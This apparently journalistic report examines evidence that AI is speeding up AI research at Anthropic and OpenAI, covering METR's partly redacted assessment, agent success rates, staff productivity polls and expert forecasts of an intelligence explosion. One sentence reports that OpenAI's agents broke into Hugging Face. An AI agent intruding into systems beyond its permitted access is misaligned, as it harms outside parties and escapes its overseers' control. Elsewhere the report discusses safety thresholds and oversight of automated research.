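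As of October, Anthropic's staff mostly used AI as an assistant. METR heard of few important contributions that AI had made entirely by itself, though it saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more. A person who uses an assistant still has to read its results and decide what to do next, so staff time limits how many projects the company can run. If AI could complete whole projects unaided, the company could run more of them without hiring anyone, as long as it had enough chips.

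METR also looked for anything likely to stop progress over the following 12 months, and found no sign that training methods, data, or compute for training or experiments would run short. This is relevant to the dispute over whether extra researchers can replace experimental compute. If the two were strong complements, a company with far more AI labour but only moderately more compute should soon find its experiments held up. METR did not see this, which is weak evidence that the bottleneck is not yet severe. METR says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and that it has little confidence in the latest version.

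These findings do not show that the research loop can sustain itself. Both Naam and Cunningham et al. calculated, before METR published these data, that the loop was below the threshold for doing so. AI can double the pace of research without each round of progress making the next one faster. To find out whether each round does speed up the next, METR would need to measure how the pace changes from one generation of models to the next, and each generation provides only one or two data points.

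### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, which Anthropic had the right to redact except where the information was already public. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they depended on the redacted material. It writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including much of the analysis of bottlenecks.

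Readers therefore cannot check the 80 per cent figure or judge the strength of the evidence behind it. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Even if readers could see the evidence, they might not be able to settle the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

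Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded to METR's assessment the day it was published. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and increase the risks by helping other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

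His argument is reasonable for details of training methods but weaker for totals such as the number of staff or the growth in experimental compute. Those totals would help outsiders separate AI's contribution from other causes without telling a rival how to train a better model. Anthropic also had mixed incentives. Its shares began trading two weeks later, and investors like fast progress, but a company that seems to be losing control of its research invites regulation. METR depends on companies for access, but it still criticised Anthropic in its other reports.

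### The August risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its own models, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research beyond what people could manage. It rated this risk as low, but less confidently than before, because its best tests of research tasks had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer shows which is better or how much they have improved. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

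METR read a private version of the same report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration had plausibly passed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

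The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates. It still matters which side of 2 a company is on, because companies attach safety commitments to thresholds. If nobody can measure a threshold precisely, the company is free to decide when it has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also thinks Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

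METR had been harsher about Anthropic's previous risk report, concluding in May 2026 that the company had not adequately supported its case, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. The disagreement in August was narrower. Both organisations thought the pace had roughly doubled, but they differed about what to tell the public.

### OpenAI's research agents

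No outside group has examined OpenAI in the same way, but the company has published more detail about what its agents do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated on 18 November 2026, estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

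Suppose a researcher has 100 tasks that would each take three hours, gives them all to agents and spends half an hour checking each result. If the agents succeed at 23 of them and the researcher does the rest from scratch, the work takes 281 hours instead of 300. With 46 successes it takes 212 hours, which is 1.4 times as fast as working without agents. Doubling the success rate therefore increases the time saved from 19 hours to 88. The real gain could be larger, because a failed attempt may still contain useful code, or smaller if mistakes take longer to find.

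OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate. Researchers may have learned what agents do well and stopped giving them other tasks, which would raise the success rate even if the models had not improved. They may also have given better models harder work, which would hide some of the progress. Using a fixed set of tasks would avoid this problem, though agents would eventually saturate those tasks, as they did Anthropic's tests.

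Success rates vary widely by kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article about OpenAI's findings.

| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
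| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

An experiment usually needs several of these steps. If an agent's chances at each step are independent, it will build an environment, launch a training run and monitor it without help only about 8 per cent of the time (0.29 × 0.35 × 0.79). This estimate is rough, because a well-prepared environment probably makes the later steps easier, but it explains how agents can be good at some parts of research while nearly every project still needs people. Success rates also vary across broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

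OpenAI's researchers use the agents far more than a household uses a chatbot. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62 per cent more than in September. Someone with a $20-a-month subscription would take ten years to spend that much. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day, about twice the September figure. In mid-August the figures were just over $600 for the median researcher and $7,000 for the heaviest tenth, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The company's real costs are probably well below its list prices, but it could have sold much of this computing power to customers.

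In October each OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, up from about half a workday in May. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at busy times, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. A researcher can start this many agents in a few minutes, without having to recruit anyone. The limit is how much of the agents' work one person can direct and check.

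### Who has the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. The researchers credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and said that AI had helped carry them out. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that this partly changed with GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November figures. Researchers working on pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea himself, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a modification.

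Researchers who worked on later phases of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Many thought agents lacked the judgement to tell promising directions from poor ones, and complained that the agents' work was sloppy and needed close checking. These accounts are more informative than a success rate because they concern the ideas that went into a finished model. But they come from only a few people, who may remember their own contributions better than an agent's suggestions. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay better than agents at choosing ideas for long.

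Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in an independent test from July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the model could not have seen the answers in its training data. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

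Two papers are too few to establish how often agents fail, and both models are older than those that produced the October figures. The authors may also have judged papers on their own questions more strictly than an ordinary reviewer would. Even so, the test measures the quality of the finished research, which OpenAI's success rates do not. An agent can complete every task on a list and still produce a poor paper if it chose the wrong experiments or drew conclusions that the results didn't support. In a company, a researcher would normally notice these mistakes before anyone relied on the result.

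Anthropic keeps an automation index to track how much of its research AI directs. It reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure would be too high if they overstated AI's role. If Claude did exactly 26 per cent of the work and people did the rest at their old speed, total output would be about 1.35 times as high. A twofold speed-up would then have to come mostly from AI helping people with the other 74 per cent, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about using AI mainly as an assistant.

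OpenAI uses a different standard and rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement in the model's system card. The April 2025 version of its safety framework defines "High" as helping every researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how researchers worked in 2024. In one internal poll that comes close to testing this definition, OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would prefer the newest internal model or a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, and 27 chose the newest model.

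This is a clear preference, though the poll was small and the respondents work for the company that makes the model. The poll is also weak evidence about the pace of research, because a team could gain an excellent engineer for each member and still wait just as long for its experiments. The framework's next level, "Critical", is closer to the acceleration outcome. A model reaches it if, for example, the company can achieve a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain this for several months.

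### From faster staff to faster progress

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, their estimate for a model called Mythos 5 was about half that. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

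Working 12 times as fast means saving 92 per cent of the time. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their savings by about 40 percentage points, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, they save about 52 per cent and work about twice as fast. They may judge their savings better than those programmers did because they have used agents for longer, but nobody has tested this.

Even an accurate estimate would overstate the effect on research, because experiments also need compute. The table shows how much total research effort rises when every researcher achieves more but the compute for experiments stays the same. It assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, the intermediate case from the models of AI research.

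| Real gain for each researcher | Rise in research effort if labour counts for a third | If labour counts for half |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 2.3 times | 3.5 times |
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |

A true twelvefold gain for every researcher could therefore produce about the doubling that METR estimates, while a twofold gain would explain only a small part of it. Researchers also duplicate some of each other's work, so progress probably rises less than effort does.

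Code output is easier to measure than productivity, but it is no better as a guide to progress. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that OpenAI's active contributors ship several times as much code as before 2025. OpenAI cautions that more lines of code do not necessarily mean more research. For example, it is now practical for researchers to have agents write programs that they use once and throw away.

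Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to use the increase in Anthropic's code to estimate how much faster researchers have become. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code and half on work that AI cannot speed up, and every advance needs both in fixed proportions. If AI then wrote the code instantly, they could spend all their time on the other work, which would double their progress and require only twice as much code. If a company's researchers produce six times as much code, at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. AI may have sped up the other work too, or people may be producing code that adds little.

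The two explanations have very different implications for progress, and the amount of code cannot show which is right. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A commenter on his post gave an example of the second explanation from experience, saying that AI had made it easier to try out product ideas but that good ones turned up about as often as before.

OpenAI put a more careful question to 101 people in its research organisation, asking what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. Someone who would give up 40 per cent of their team apparently expects the other 60 per cent to achieve at least as much with agents as the full team would without them. This implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far less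 than the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's polls.

The two answers also agree fairly well with each other. If labour counts for a third of research effort and compute for two thirds, losing 40 per cent of the staff would cancel out a 19 per cent increase in output from agents, and losing 30 per cent of the compute would cancel out a 27 per cent increase. The choices are hypothetical, and a manager who would trade away colleagues in a survey might not do so in practice. But the question makes people think about what they would lose, which they don't have to do when they name a large number in a poll.

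OpenAI's test scores suggest an effect of similar size. On the company's internal version of the Epoch index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17 per cent faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year for the best models from any developer since late 2024. The true change may be larger, because Epoch's period includes most of OpenAI's and therefore some of the same speed-up. OpenAI's gains may also have been slowed when it paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 to improve security, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

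Still, the time agents worked grew elevenfold between May and October. If agents were close substitutes for researchers, this should have visibly affected progress by now. It may not have because the work agents did in October would mostly improve models that OpenAI has yet to release. Researchers may also have given the first agents their most useful tasks and later ones less valuable work, such as repeating an experiment with slightly different settings. The scores of models trained in 2027 should help to distinguish between these explanations if OpenAI also discloses how much its compute and staff have grown.

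## Forecasts and expert surveys

Economists who assume that AI will outdo people at most tasks by 2030 still expect the American economy to grow by only about 3.5 per cent a year. Some forecasters who follow AI closely expect it to take over AI research in 2027. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because the economists are forecasting economic growth and the others are forecasting when AI will be able to do AI research.

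### Growth if AI advances quickly

The most detailed growth forecasts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (AI company staff and policy researchers), 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters (people who have predicted political and economic events unusually well in forecasting tournaments).

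Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of the jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, cuts research projects from years to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14 per cent.

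Participants then forecast the average annual growth of American output from 2045 to 2049, first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario. They also gave a low figure, with a 10 per cent chance that growth would fall below it, and a high figure, with a 10 per cent chance that growth would exceed it. The table shows the median answers.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | Low and high figures if rapid |
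|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% and 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% and 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% and 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% and 7.1% |

The typical economist therefore saw only about a 10 per cent chance of growth above 7 per cent, even with AI that surpasses people at most tasks. No group's median forecast came near the 30 per cent growth that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive. Growth of 3.5 per cent would still make the economy about 25 per cent larger in 2050 than the economists' overall forecast implies.

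The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow adoption. Even in the rapid scenario, they thought generative AI would assist with only 24 per cent of working hours in 2030, rising to 62 per cent in 2050. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

Some features of the survey may have lowered the forecasts. Karger and colleagues think the website may have anchored participants to past growth rates by displaying them prominently. Participants who departed from the rapid scenario usually assumed slower progress in robotics than it described. In that scenario, robots would do much of the physical work that economic models treat as a weak link. The questions covered only the late 2020s and late 2040s, so the answers would not reflect a boom that began and ended in the 2030s. Only about 3 per cent of the invited experts completed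 the survey, which took eight hours on average.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that published growth estimates vary widely largely because AI researchers expect general AI and most economists do not. Cunningham, the METR economist, made a similar argument in 2025. If this explanation is right, economists who assume very capable AI should forecast very fast growth, but most of those in the survey did not.

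Karger and colleagues also broke down the variation in the economists' forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about what growth would be in a given scenario accounted for 16 per cent of it, while disagreement about how likely the scenarios were accounted for only 0.3 per cent. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

The 0.3 per cent is so small partly because these economists think rapid AI progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. The middle half of them put the probability of the rapid scenario between about 7 and 20 per cent. That 13-point gap in probability, applied to one extra point of growth, changes the growth forecast by only 0.13 points. If they expected 30 per cent growth in the rapid scenario, the same gap would change the forecast by more than 3 points. Disagreement about AI's abilities therefore affects growth forecasts much more among people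 who expect those abilities to transform the economy.

The scenarios also limit what participants can express. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* criticises the institute for offering the same kind of three-way choice in another survey. Participants who expect less progress than the slow scenario describes still have to choose it, and those who expect AI far beyond human ability have to choose the rapid one. Karger and colleagues accept that their survey may not capture the most extreme expectations of people in the industry.

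### Surveys about an acceleration

The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers how likely it is that an argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. The argument is that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, and about half of those who answered this question gave the argument at least an even chance. AI Impacts ran another round in December 2024, two months before Anthropic released its first coding agent, so neither round can reflect what researchers have since learned from using agents.

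A pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute used a lower threshold, a threefold acceleration, and also covered what would follow. Its respondents were only 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power, so a model trained with twice the compute, using algorithms that need half as much, counts as a fourfold increase. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year over those six years, or a millionfold in total, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to match that in two years.

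The experts' median answer was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. When both groups assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, close to the experts' 20.5 per cent. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

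The groups disagreed much more about the effects outside AI. METR asked about extreme events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but they still disagreed. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that general AI had arrived and would change energy use enormously. The superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such a change.

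METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. But the results fit the economists' survey, in which people who assumed the same AI progress still disagreed about its effects.

### Forecasts from models and trends

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts mainly on models and trend lines. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave director Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" as mid-2028, compared with late 2029 a few months earlier. An automated coder is an AI system good enough at writing software that an AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

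By August the forecasts had moved slightly earlier, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group had previously extended METR's trend in the length of programming tasks AI can complete, but nobody knew what length would correspond to full automation. It now preferred to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up engineers. To do this, it subtracted 1 from the speed-up and estimated how long the remainder takes to double. For example, if engineers work three times as fast with AI, the remainder is 2. After two doublings the remainder is 8, so engineers work nine times as fast.

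On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) released a much more dramatic forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Such a system would be so capable that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

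METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 per cent even in the most aggressive version of their model. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

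| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research gains per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

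These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Several depend on data from Anthropic, and some use its employees' estimates of their own productivity, which METR considers very weak evidence. The February date comes from a model that had just failed to predict the speed-up, and Lifland and colleagues could not work out why. Its forecast is later if its runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

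The 1.7 is uncertain too. If the overall figure is 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at about 1.24-fold, much closer to what the group had expected. Lifland and colleagues say they hurried to publish and may have made errors, but doubt that any errors would change their main conclusions.

### Who changed their minds

Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that one would arrive before 2029, and he now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

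The most alarming forecast came from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" of the government's overthrow or of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. The magazine calls such a short timetable an outlier. Most people in the AI safety community think extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

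These changes of mind should not count as independent pieces of evidence, because many of the people involved belong to a small circle and were reacting to the same report. They also could not see the report's most informative evidence. One sceptic said the report "is missing too much" to settle the matter, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among the most worried, also wants much more concrete evidence.

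Mowshowitz changed his view only slightly because he already expected a large speed-up. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Unless there is a slowdown, however, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's task-length chart and the *AI 2027* scenario greatly overstate what AI can do at work. In OpenAI's records, the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than either would predict. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which most tests leave out. He also cites data from Google, but little from Anthropic because it has not released comparable detail.

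Naam's evidence is stronger against forecasts that AI will work alone than against METR's finding, which mostly reflects staff using AI as an assistant. OpenAI's agents also improved a great deal on longer tasks during 2026, though they did not reach the 80 per cent success rate that Naam uses.

### What counts as human-level AI

Small changes in a question can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two answers from the AI Impacts survey. Researchers' median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can do every task better than people, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates were earlier than in the previous year's survey, the first by 13 years and the second by 48.

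The forecasts from the AI Futures Project and the economists' survey also differ partly because they concern different milestones. A superhuman AI researcher doesn't need a robot body, whereas the survey's rapid scenario includes robots that work in any home or factory by 2030. Someone could expect the AI researcher in 2027 and still consider the rapid scenario unlikely. Economic growth could then remain ordinary for several years after AI took over AI research, while companies built the robots and adopted the software.

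People who choose to work on AI forecasting may also expect more from AI than the average economist does. But this selection explains only part of the disagreement, because respondents to Karger and colleagues' survey differed more within groups than between them.

### How past forecasts turned out

Experts have often underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, but the problems change over time, and later ones could be harder.

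This record is a good reason to give rapid AI progress more than the 14 per cent chance that economists gave it, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast the economy will grow. If the economists became certain of the rapid scenario and kept their other views, their growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise only from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent. The institute saw a similar pattern in February 2026, when a separate panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' participants had but made almost the same economic forecasts.

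A test score depends mainly on the model, and researchers can check a forecast of it within months. Economic growth also depends on whether firms reorganise, regulators give permission, workers find other jobs and investors fund enough machines. Nobody has a record of predicting how these groups would respond to human-level AI, because it has never existed. The superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, and nobody can score even the survey's nearer growth forecasts, for 2025 to 2029, until 2030.
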